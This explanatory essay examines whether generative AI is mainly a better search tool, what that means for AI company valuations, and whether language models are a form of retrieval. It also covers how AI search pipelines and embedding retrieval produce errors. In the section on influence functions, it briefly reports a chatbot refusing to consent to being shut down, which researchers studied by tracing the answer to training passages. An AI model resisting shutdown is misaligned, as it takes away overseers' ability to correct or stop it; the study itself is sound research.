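# Generative AI as a better search tool: how far the claim holds, and what it implies for AI company valuations

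## What the claim says and who has made it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Most people use it through a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts text. The companies that build these models have since become some of the most valuable in the world. By June 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were each valued at close to $1 trillion, and neither made a profit (Lichtenberg, 2026, *At some point you've got to make money*).

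Some economists, investors and researchers think AI company valuations rest on a mistake about what the technology is good for. They say language models are most reliable for finding and condensing existing information, which makes them a better search tool, and that a better search tool cannot earn enough to support the valuations. This view (the "search claim") has no single author, and the people who come closest to it disagree about important parts of it.

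### Search engines, language models and AI search

A search engine does most of its work before anyone types a query. Google divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Crawling programs find and download web pages. Indexing programs analyse each page and store the results in a database. In the serving stage, the engine matches the user's query against the index and ranks the matching pages by relevance, using factors such as the user's location and device.

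A search engine's index works like the one at the back of a book. It lists the pages that contain each word, so the engine can answer a search for "lawn weeds" by comparing lists instead of rereading the web. This lets it search, in a fraction of a second, what Google says are hundreds of billions of pages and other items. The user gets links to pages that may be wrong, but the pages exist and the user can open them.

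A language model has no such list. Its developers have it predict each next word in a vast quantity of text, and adjust billions of internal numbers to make the right word more probable. To answer a question, the model calculates a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After a question about an obscure film, several titles may be about equally probable, and the model will usually produce one of them anyway. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a fluent statement that is false or has no support in its sources.

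In *Is ChatGPT Really a “Code Red” for Google Search?*, published at the end of 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus contrasted search engines with language models. A search engine is a database whose owner can replace one entry at a time. A language model holds relationships between pieces of text, and updating it typically meant retraining it, which could take weeks or months. ChatGPT therefore did not know who owned Twitter, which had changed hands that autumn. A language model on its own has no pages to fetch, though some theorists still class it as a retrieval technology because its output recombines its training text.

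AI search combines the two systems. A language model first turns the user's question into several related queries, a step Google calls query fan-out. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, the queries might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". A search engine retrieves results for each query, and the model writes a single answer from them, usually with links. Nikola Todorovic, a search director at Google, described this sequence in a podcast that Search Engine Journal covered. Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

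Fetching pages solves the Twitter problem because the model now works from current text. But the model still writes its answer by predicting text, so the answer can differ from the pages it cites. According to Fortune (2023), CNN found that in the first public demonstration of Microsoft's AI search, in February 2023, Bing credited some answers to sources that did not contain the information.

### Three propositions

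The search claim combines three propositions, each of which could be true while the others are false:

1. Finding and condensing existing information is the most reliable use of language models.
2. Their other uses are too unreliable, or too small as businesses, to matter much.
3. Revenue of the size that search brings in cannot justify the current valuations of AI companies.

The claim about reliability compares AI search with other uses of the models. AI search could often give wrong answers and still be the most reliable use if models did everything else worse, or it could be highly accurate and still come second to programming. Someone could dismiss the other uses either because the tools do those jobs badly or because customers will not pay much even when the tools do them well.

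The proposition about revenue depends heavily on what "search size" means, because search can be a very large business. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. Michigan Public reported the fall as 9% in *Google shares drop $100 billion* (2023), which implies that Alphabet, which earned most of its revenue from advertising, had been worth about $1.1 trillion. Perplexity, a startup built around AI search, was valued at $18 billion in July 2025, according to Fortune. Neither company is a clean measure of what search is worth, since Alphabet also owns YouTube and a cloud business, and Perplexity was a young entrant. But the two figures differ about sixtyfold, so anyone who says that search cannot support a given valuation has to say which is the better guide.

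The conclusion that AI companies are overvalued does not depend on the premise that models are good at search. If models were bad at search and everything else, the valuations would be even harder to justify. Success in programming alone would not justify them either, because a service can work very well and still cost more to provide than it earns.

### The financial terms

Fernhill, an invented company, illustrates how the financial figures differ. It sells AI search by subscription and earns $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on, up to $12 million in December.

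Fernhill's recognized revenue for the year is $78 million, the sum of the twelve monthly figures. Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules, which tie it to service already delivered. A customer who pays $120 in December for twelve months of service starting that month adds only $10 to the year's figure.

Fernhill's run rate in December is $144 million, which is that month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This is its current pace, and Fernhill has never taken in that much in a year. The figure will underestimate the following year's revenue if Fernhill keeps growing and overestimate it if subscribers cancel. News reports often call a run rate annualized revenue. An article in 404 Media on Goldman Sachs's doubts about AI put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $1.6 billion in late 2023 and $3.4 billion by mid-2024.

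At the end of the year, a fund pays $100 million for 5% of Fernhill's shares. At that price, all the shares together would cost $2 billion, which is Fernhill's valuation, though the company has received only $100 million. The valuation is about 26 times Fernhill's recognized revenue and 14 times its run rate, so a writer can make the price look nearly twice as high by comparing it with recognized revenue instead of run rate. An investor who thinks 25 times yearly profit is a fair price would want Fernhill to earn $80 million a year, which is more than its entire recognized revenue, so the price makes sense only if the company is expected to grow.

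Fernhill spends the $100 million on chips that should last five years. This is capital spending, which means money spent on long-lived assets. In the AI industry, these are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. Fernhill pays the cash at once, but its accounts spread the cost at $20 million a year, so a company's reported profit can look healthier than its bank balance while it is building. In June 2024 Goldman Sachs expected capital spending on AI by technology companies and others to reach about $1 trillion over the coming years, including spending on power grids.

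### Marcus in 2023

Marcus's doubts began with search. In the last days of 2022 he tried two queries from a friend, an author who had hoped to use ChatGPT as a smarter search engine but had got nothing usable from it. One was for an opinion poll on whether Americans feel they must watch what they say, and the other was for a British comedy about Orthodox Jews from the early 2000s. YouChat, a chatbot designed for search, offered *A Mighty Wind*, which is neither British nor about Orthodox Jews, and gave poll numbers that changed when Marcus asked again. Perplexity linked to a real survey, but it was mainly about religion. Marcus found the right poll halfway down a page of ordinary search results. A handful of queries to products that were weeks or months old cannot establish an error rate, but they show the kind of error he had in mind.

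When Alphabet's shares fell a few weeks later because of Bard's mistake, Marcus (2023) pointed out in *Oops! How Google bombed* that Microsoft's new Bing had been admired even though it had similar faults. That summer, in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, he argued that valuations assumed markets worth trillions of dollars, while actual revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. Most of it came from helping programmers and writing copy. He expected both uses to last, since programmers have the training to catch a model's mistakes and marketers need a lot of text, but he thought them far too small to justify the valuations. Search was perhaps the only use that he and Roger McNamee, a veteran technology investor, found economically compelling. But he thought hallucination did the most damage in search, and he saw no reason to expect a fix soon. Without one, he wrote,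 "the bubble could easily burst."

Marcus thus reached the search claim's conclusion while rejecting its first premise. He argued that models were dependable enough for code but failed at search, which is nearly the reverse of the usual version. His premise about revenue was out of date within months, when OpenAI alone had a run rate above $1 billion. Audits of AI search can check his premise about hallucination.

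### Covello in 2024

The best-known statement from inside finance appeared in *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report edited by Nathan and Grimberg (2024) and published on 25 June 2024. Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, first questioned whether AI would justify its cost. With more than $1 trillion of spending ahead, he asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" He said the internet had been cheap from the start, so Amazon could undersell the bookseller Barnes & Noble because it had no shops to maintain. AI, he argued, was instead replacing low-wage work with extremely expensive technology. He also doubted that the cost would fall far enough, because pressure from Intel's competitors had made earlier chips cheaper, but at the time only Nvidia could make the processors AI required.

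He was also critical of the technology. He thought programming was its most promising use, but only as a way to do existing work more efficiently. His own department had found that AI could update historical data in its company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost. He said even basic summaries were often "illegible and nonsensical".

In this part of the interview, Covello counted better search among the most plausible uses of AI, but thought it much more likely to help employees find information faster than to help them find better information. The difference matters for profit. Finding a company filing in one minute instead of ten saves an analyst nine minutes, while finding a filing that everyone else missed may lead to better advice, which clients may pay more for. Covello expected mostly time savings. A firm's competitors can buy the same tool, and competition then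 passes the savings on to customers, so no firm can raise its prices or margins. Zitron (2024), in *Pop Culture*, a newsletter commentary on the interview, paraphrased the point as "finding better information faster", which loses the distinction.

This reasoning applies to companies that use AI. It does not show that companies selling AI will earn little, because firms keep paying for electricity and accounting software even though their rivals have them too. To draw a conclusion about the valuations of AI companies, Covello also needs his argument about cost.

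In the same report, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu was also doubtful about summarizing, which he listed among the open-ended tasks where he expected smaller savings than in simple programming. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of the economy's tasks, and reckoned that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. Assuming average labour savings of 27%, he estimated that productivity would rise by at most 0.66% over the decade, or 0.53% after an allowance for harder tasks. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, forecast a 9% rise. He expected falling costs to make far more automation worthwhile, and he counted new kinds of work that Acemoglu left out.

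Covello made this judgement in mid-2024, about the models of that time. He said investors' enthusiasm might fade if important uses did not appear within the next 12 to 18 months, but advised them to keep their shares in chip makers in the meantime. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), he conceded that consumer adoption had far exceeded his expectations and that the technology had made "incredible progress", but he doubted the economics at least as much as before.

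### Later versions, and the evidence that could test them

*Not so Deep Thoughts about Deep AI*, by the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2025), comes closest to making the whole claim. Quiggin had replaced Google with Kagi, a search engine that answers questions with links, and he rated the reports of OpenAI's Deep Research, which surveys the literature on a topic, about as highly as the work of a competent research assistant. He doubted that any of this would repay the investment, because rivals can copy a language model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, already charged much less than ChatGPT. He added in the comments that AI, like email, is useful, but that "no company is ever going to make much money out of it". He did not dismiss uses other than search, since he thought AI had already changed programming jobs a good deal. Mike Huben, a reader who studies a family of wasps, tried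 Deep Research on that subject and found almost everything in its answer equivocal or wrong.

*Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy* (Davies, 2026) gives another reason to expect little new revenue. Google already charges advertisers as much as they will pay, and any extra time people spend with its AI search mostly comes from other sites that carry advertisements. The gain looks small compared with the capital spending. This argument applies to Google and to the economy as a whole, but a newcomer that took advertising away from Google would still profit.

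The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) also makes a technical case against uses other than search, arguing that larger models get better at reproducing what they have seen but not necessarily at handling what they have not. Researchers can test this directly with problems that have no published answer and with trials in programming and other paid work. Whether such uses are too small is a separate question, to be answered from records of what people ask chatbots to do and company accounts of what customers pay for.

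Audits that compare AI answers with their cited sources, and experiments that give some people a chatbot and others a search engine, measure how well models find and condense information. Showing that this is their *most* reliable use also requires comparing those results with results from other tasks. Accuracy scores cannot settle the claim about valuations, which depends on revenue, costs and share prices.

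## Is a language model a form of retrieval?

A language model on its own has no index and returns no documents, so calling it a form of retrieval takes some argument. The best-known case comes from the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They argue that people are wrong to see large models as intelligent agents. They place the models in a line of inventions that includes writing, print and internet search, which they call cultural technologies because they let people use what others have found out.

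Farrell and colleagues also compare language models with markets and bureaucracies, which they call social technologies. The price of bread sums up a great deal about harvests and wages, and a shopper can act on it without knowing about either. It also leaves things out, such as the bakery's carbon emissions. They think a language model condenses text in a similar way, keeping the broad patterns and losing detail. But they distinguish it from a search engine or a library catalogue, which summarizes what exists, because a model can also rework it, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language.

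### Shalizi's account

A month later, Shalizi (2025) put the point more bluntly in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calling language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". His reasoning starts from what training does, which he illustrates with a job-application letter.

The training text contains a great many such letters, and training brings the model's word probabilities close to the patterns in them. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole text:

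P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

A language model estimates how likely any given sequence of words is to appear in text like its training text.

A prompt narrows this distribution to the texts that might follow that prompt. Statisticians call this conditioning. A request for a job-application letter makes recipes and sonnets very unlikely, and naming the job and the employer makes most letters unlikely too.

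Exact matches soon run out. Perhaps nobody has ever posted a letter from a veterinary nurse who wants to work nights at an aquarium, in which case a simple table of word frequencies would have no entry for it. The model handles this by smoothing, which means estimating from similar cases. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that it gives letters to zoos a weight of 70% and letters to animal hospitals a weight of 30%. If "exotic species" follows "experience with" in 60% of the zoo letters and 10% of the hospital letters, the estimated chance that it does so in the aquarium letter is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. In current models, a component called attention does much of this weighting. Shalizi regards it as a version of kernel smoothing, an old statistical method for averaging over nearby cases.

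Smoothing also loses detail, because treating two cases as similar means ignoring some of their differences. For example, the zoo letters may contribute a confident sentence about cleaning cages that is useless to an aquarium.

The nurse who sends the letter is relying on the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier letters, the people who wrote job-hunting handbooks, and the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi sees the model as a go-between that connects the nurse with all of them, as a card catalogue once connected readers with authors. His account explains how a model can write a new letter, and it does not assume that the model understands aquariums. The account would also apply to any other method that learned the distribution well enough, not only to neural networks.

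In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk at a New York University workshop in March 2026, Shalizi (2026) widened the description to "information retrieval and synthesis". In a fuller text of the talk, which the economist Brad DeLong reposted, Shalizi accepts that models produce things they could never have memorized. He thinks they do it with formulas, meaning templates, genres, stock phrases and every other recurring pattern in writing. People rely on formulas too. Scientific papers follow a standard order, and the singers of oral epics built their verses from set phrases. Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who used "intelligence" for something that belongs to one person and "intellect" for the shared stock of methods and symbols, such as the alphabet, that outlives its inventors. In Shalizi's view, a language model offers mechanized intellect, "not original,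 creative, problem-solving intelligence".

### Tracing answers back to the training text

For evidence, Shalizi points to influence functions, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied to models with up to 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). An influence function estimates how a model's answer would change if its developers added one more copy of a particular passage to the training text. Retraining the model for every passage would cost far too much, so the researchers approximate the result with calculus:

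influence of a passage on an answer = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L)

Here ∇L describes how the model's error on the passage changes as its parameters change, which determines the direction in which training on the passage would move them. H measures how sharply the error on the rest of the training data rises as the parameters move in each direction, and ∇f describes how the probability of the answer changes with the parameters. A score of 1 means the extra copy would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7.

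Grosse and colleagues searched for the training passages that most influenced a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage they found was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which a spaceship's crew are about to abandon its computer, Hal. Another highly ranked passage described a man close to death in a desert. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the chatbot's answer, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America.

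No single passage mattered much, although the Hal passage makes it look as if the model had found an old story and adapted it. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. No passage scored above 1 for any of the eight answers that the researchers plotted. They concluded that models do not typically answer by memorizing a handful of passages. They examined models before any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and could search only part of the training text.

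A bigger difficulty is that influence does not imply retrieval. Statisticians devised influence functions in the 1970s for models much simpler than language models. For example, an estate agent could fit a line through the prices and floor areas of past house sales, then calculate how much each sale shifted the line. Every sale would have some influence, but the agent could use the line to price a house that was never on the market without retrieving anything.

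In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the 35-billion-parameter model. For the maths problems, it almost never did, even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one maths problem tended to influence the answers to others of the same type with different numbers. For problems about the slope of a line, the influential documents often contained the formula or code that applied it. Ruis and colleagues called this approach to reasoning "unlike retrieval".

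Shalizi can accept that finding, since a rule for calculating slopes is the sort of formula he has in mind. The finding counts against the cruder view that models look up stored answers to everything. The method is also in dispute. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. That would weaken Shalizi's evidence and the evidence against him about equally. However, Ruis and colleagues tested the method and found that removing influential documents from a model's fine-tuning data hurt its accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

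### What would count against the thesis

Retrieval ordinarily means finding stored documents or passages that match a request. A language model without a search tool does this only when it recites something it has memorized. Shalizi uses the word much more broadly. If retrieval includes any new combination of learned patterns, then a barrister drafting a contract and a composer writing a fugue are both retrieving.

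The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* describes someone asking the chatbot Claude to answer a history question in iambic pentameter. Claude produced a clumsy but recognizable attempt about President Rutherford B. Hayes. The training text probably contained few such exchanges or none, and nobody could have found the poem with a search engine. Shalizi could say that smoothing had combined what people write about presidents with what they write in verse, and that may well be right. But this explanation uses "retrieval" in the wide sense, so it doesn't support the conclusion that models are good only for search, which depends on the ordinary sense.

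The thesis still excludes some things. Shalizi denied in 2025 that language models are reasoning or planning systems, or agents with goals of their own. Farrell and colleagues wrote that people and animals can build new models of a changing world and revise them as evidence comes in, and that language models are very far from doing so. They expected a language model to be most accurate in situations common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. It would count against these claims if a model did about as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones, which researchers on automated planning have tested for years. It would also count against them if a model solved a problem by a method that nobody had written down, and the recent mathematical proofs by AI bear on this.

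### Kambhampati's approximate retrieval

The planning tests come from Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, a model rebuilds text word by word, so it cannot guarantee an accurate copy even of something in its training data. Kambhampati thought this inexactness caused both the models' apparent creativity and their hallucinations.

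This sounds much like Shalizi's account, but Shalizi is mainly concerned with where the content of an answer comes from. Kambhampati wanted to know whether a model can work out a plan it has not seen, and he used a test that a model could in principle pass.

Kambhampati's research group tested language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. It is a standard exercise in the field, with many worked examples online. The group then made a disguised version with the same rules but with moves given names such as "attack", "feast" and "succumb". The new names make no difference to an ordinary planning program, which only follows the rules, but they should badly hurt a system that depends on resemblance to puzzles it has seen. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, solved about 30% of the original puzzles, and its score collapsed on the disguised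 ones. Kambhampati concluded that the model had been retrieving.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did much better. The group reported in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It also solved 37.3% of a version with randomized names, on which earlier models had scored zero, though its accuracy fell quickly on harder puzzles. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and a range of problems from a planning competition. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones, while GPT-5 solved 205 of the ordinary problems and 152 of the disguised ones.

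GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its score when the familiar names were removed, so they still helped it somewhat. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had only a modest gap, but it wrote far more intermediate text on the disguised problems. It also recognized four of the problem types in its working, which may have helped. Even so, a model that only matched new puzzles to similar-looking old ones should have done about as badly as GPT-4.1, so on Kambhampati's own test, approximate retrieval no longer explains what the best models do.

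### How reinforcement learning changes the picture

The main difference between GPT-4.1 and the newer models is an extra stage of training. Shalizi describes a model that reproduces the distribution of its training text, but he granted in a footnote to his 2025 essay that developers can aim for a different distribution. He called this "tilting" and said that reinforcement learning from human feedback already does it to some extent. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.

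Reasoning models such as o1 also learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or code that must pass a test. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model learns from reasoning steps it generated itself, so it needs far fewer worked examples from people.

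Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of every 100 attempts, and training makes each correct attempt 100 times as likely relative to each wrong one. The odds of a correct answer rise from 2:98 to 200:98, so the model is right about two-thirds of the time and usually writes answers that it rarely wrote before. But if it had never solved the problem, this training would not have helped, because there would have been no correct attempts to make more likely.

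Researchers disagree about how much that limit matters. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) discusses an earlier study that gave models many tries at each problem. In that study, reinforcement learning often made models more likely to answer correctly on the first try, but it did not widen the range of problems they could eventually solve, and sometimes narrowed it. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a model with a 2% success rate on a problem has about a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 200 tries. The 2026 paper reports that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model beyond its original range. A model that has mastered easier problems may produce its first correct answer to a harder one, which training can then reinforce.

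Shalizi's best reply rests on the earlier study, which suggests that the solutions were already in the distribution and training only made them more likely to appear. But knowing which attempt is correct is valuable in itself. Anyone can list the 10,000 settings of a four-digit lock, but finding the one that opens it requires trying them. The checking program identifies the correct attempts, and that information need not appear anywhere in the training text. Part of what the user gets therefore comes from trial and error rather than from the authors Shalizi describes.

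### The authors' replies

In 2024 Kambhampati argued that fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems only turned planning into retrieval from memory. He describes the newer reasoning models differently. In *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) wrote that the extra training amounts to "compiling the signal from the verifier into the model parameters". They accept that this training improves results, but object to treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thinking, because that text can be illogical even when the answer is right. One could still describe reasoning models as retrieving from memory, but the memory would then contain the results of the model's own attempts.

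Farrell and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2025. They counted the workers who rate answers among the people whose knowledge the models pass on, and observed that even the newest reasoning models regularly start from a conversation with a human user. Their answer accounts for human feedback better than for automatic checks, which need no human rater.

That August, Farrell gave a deeper reason for doubt in *Large language models are cultural technologies*, a post in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. Children learn about cause and effect by trying things out. Language models have no such direct contact with the world, he argued, so they are poorly placed to make discoveries. Automatic checks provide a narrow form of contact, because a program either runs or crashes. How much this helps depends on how much useful work can be checked this way. Much of programming and mathematics can be,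 but a letter cannot.

The replies from 2026 treat reinforcement learning as an adjustment to what is still mostly a model of text. In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), a summary of Shalizi's talk, the computer scientist Ben Recht described model output as predicted text "warped by some selective post-training". Shalizi had considered writing up the talk, but he referred readers to Recht in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), a note on his blog Three-Toed Sloth.

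Farrell and Shalizi restated their position that May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They described language models as "no more than coarse-grainings" of their training text (simplified summaries that keep the main patterns), processed further to seem more natural and carry out more complex tasks. They added that the models are "also no less", and called it astonishing that anyone can now work with whole bodies of culture in ordinary language. They also repeated their warning that developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare situations, and that users may get no sign when the model has reached one.

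The warning is reasonable, and GPT-5's lower score on disguised problems is consistent with it. But the term "later processing" understates what seems to have taken OpenAI's models from solving 0 disguised problems to solving 152. The thesis is still a good account of where models get most of their material, though it doesn't reliably predict what they can do with it once developers have trained them against a reliable check on their answers.

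### Retrieval and economic value

Even if Shalizi were right about everything, he would have explained where a model's output comes from but not what it is worth. A structural engineer who certifies a balcony uses formulas that anyone can look up in a textbook. The owner pays for someone to choose the right formulas and apply them correctly to this balcony. A wrong answer could be worth much less than nothing, so the value of the work depends heavily on the engineer's reliability, but not on whether the engineer invented the formulas.

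DeLong made a similar point in his comments on Shalizi's talk. He wrote that the hardest part of a problem is often deciding which earlier thinker or model to follow, and he thought language models had an advantage there because they can try so many so quickly. Farrell and Shalizi give an example from government. The files in a field office in Nebraska may become useful only when someone combines them with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. The organization already has all this information, but no one in it knows what the pieces show together. A language model can help combine them, though it will lose some detail.

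The people who developed the thesis do not use it to argue that AI is a small business. Farrell wrote in 2025 that manipulating cultural templates at scale "can provide a lot of value added". He, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans argued that classing models with print and markets implies a greater potential impact, because those earlier technologies helped transform whole societies.

Who profits from language models depends on competition and costs, not on whether the product is called retrieval. Farrell and colleagues note that distributors of information profit when they can get it cheaply from the people who produce it, and they worry that a few owners of large models could keep much of the gain. That would be good for AI companies' revenue. Quiggin expects the opposite, because rivals can copy a model and undercut its price.

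## Why AI search gives wrong answers

AI search can give wrong answers because retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) involves several steps between the question and the answer, and an error can occur at each one. It should still be more dependable than a language model on its own, because the model can read a relevant page before it answers.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks an AI search service, "Can I take my dog on the last ferry to Ardholm on Sunday?" (Ardholm is an invented island.) The correct answer is no, because the ferry company allows dogs only on the open deck, and the crew closes that deck for the last sailing.

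Some services first decide whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five AI search systems on topics trending on Google in September 2025. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o with an optional search tool, answered a query about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death by stating that he was alive. Hatton had just died, and the model had no recent information about him.

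If the service does search, the model rewrites the question as one or more queries, such as "Ardholm ferry Sunday timetable" and "dogs on ferries". The second query omits the island's name, so it will return other companies' rules. A system can also resolve an ambiguity incorrectly. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers above its search results, made only one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia because it confused the country with the US state. An outsider cannot tell whether that confusion began with the query or at a later step.

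Next, the system fetches passages. A keyword search scores pages by the query's words, usually giving rare words more weight, so it may miss a page that contains "pets" when the user wrote "dogs". The main alternative uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for every passage in advance, then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This matches "dogs" with "pets", but it may also return the rules for a different island's ferry, because they mean nearly the same thing. Systems often cut pages into short passages before indexing them, which may separate the rule about dogs from the note about the last sailing.

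The system then ranks the passages, and the model receives only those near the top. A travel blog from 2023 might push out the company's current page. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the AI search they built for RedNote, a Chinese social media app. Before writing an answer, their model plans what the user needs to know and filters the fetched material, which can be noisy, outdated, repetitive or contradictory.

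Even when the model has the right passage, it may write that dogs can travel on deck and leave out an exception the passage states. Engineers call this a failure of faithfulness because the answer departs from its source.

Finally, the system attaches citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes links to pages that do not exist from links to real pages that do not support the claim. A user who clicks a dead link sees the problem at once, but has to read a real page to find that it does not support the claim. Citations can also stop matching their claims in systems that divide the work among several models, since each model may summarize another's notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) proposes a way to locate such errors by comparing each model's output with the exact input it received.

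### How small errors multiply

Suppose an AI search service fetches the right page for 90% of questions. The right page can itself be mistaken, so suppose it is correct 95% of the time, and that the model reads it faithfully 95% of the time. The share of answers that are sound at every step is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Nearly one in five answers has a fault, although no single step fails more than one time in ten. If a question depends on three separate facts, each with an 81% chance of being sound, all three will be sound only about 54% of the time.

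These percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated. If the same obscure questions cause trouble at every step, the failures overlap and more than 81% of questions get through without one. A failed step doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because another page may contain the fact or the model may have learned it in training. If a step fails for 19% of questions and the model still answers a third of those correctly, it answers about 87% of all questions correctly.

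By the same arithmetic, fetching the right page 99% of the time would raise the share of sound answers from 81% to 89%, while perfectly faithful reading would raise it only to about 86%. A user who opens the cited page can catch the AI's misreading, but will probably believe a mistake on the page itself.

### What an embedding cannot return

Fetching documents by embedding has a geometric limit. An embedding with two numbers is a point on a flat surface, and systems usually scale all embeddings to the same length, which puts the points on a circle. If four documents sit at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock on this circle and the system returns the two nearest to the query, those two are always neighbours. No query can return the documents at 12 and 6 together, even if they are the only two that answer the question.

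Adding a third number solves this case, because the four documents can then sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid. Every pair shares an edge, and the query can point to the middle of any edge. Larger collections and longer lists of results generally need more numbers (dimensions).

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, turned this into an inequality. They consider a collection of n documents in which some query must be able to return every possible group of k. They also require a margin: each document in the group must score at least 2γ higher than any document outside it, so that small disturbances do not change the result. If the embeddings have d dimensions, then

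number of possible groups ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

The proof uses a packing argument. Each group needs its own query, the margin means any two of these queries are at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere.

With γ at 0.1, which the researchers consider roughly typical, the right-hand side is 11ᵈ. For a million documents, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions to be able to return any possible pair, 52 for any group of 10, and 3,296 for any group of 1,000. Embeddings for web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. The formula therefore rules out some long lists of results, but the minimum for the handful of passages that an AI search answer typically needs is far below these sizes.

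Real systems do much worse than the formula requires. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT from 50,000 short documents about invented people and the things they like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, such as Hawaiian pizza, and exactly two documents are correct. All the correct documents come from a pool of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair. The best embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results, while BM25, an old keyword search method, was almost perfect. But when the researchers replaced the things people liked with synonyms in a 46-document version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.

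Geometry alone cannot explain these failures, because 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version and the models had at least 1,024. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that the number of dimensions needed depends on the margin, which is the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. If even a tiny margin is acceptable, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any k documents from a collection of any size, so five dimensions could separate every pair among billions of documents. Such an embedding would be useless in practice, because the slightest change to a document could alter the results. But even the best possible margin only needs dimensions in proportion to k log n, where n is the number of documents, so the requirement rises slowly as the collection grows.

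*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) found that embedding-based search misses documents mostly because of how it turns the query into numbers. The researchers kept the document embeddings (the numbers that represent each document) unchanged for 20 collections. For each query, they then calculated the numbers that would retrieve as many of the correct documents as possible. On nearly all the collections, these ideal queries found at least 95% of the correct documents. Real embedding models rarely found more than half, even after further training on similar queries. The comparison favours the ideal queries, because the researchers used the correct answers to calculate them, and there may be no single rule for converting words into numbers that would produce them all. Still, it shows that the correct documents could usually be found without changing the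 document embeddings.

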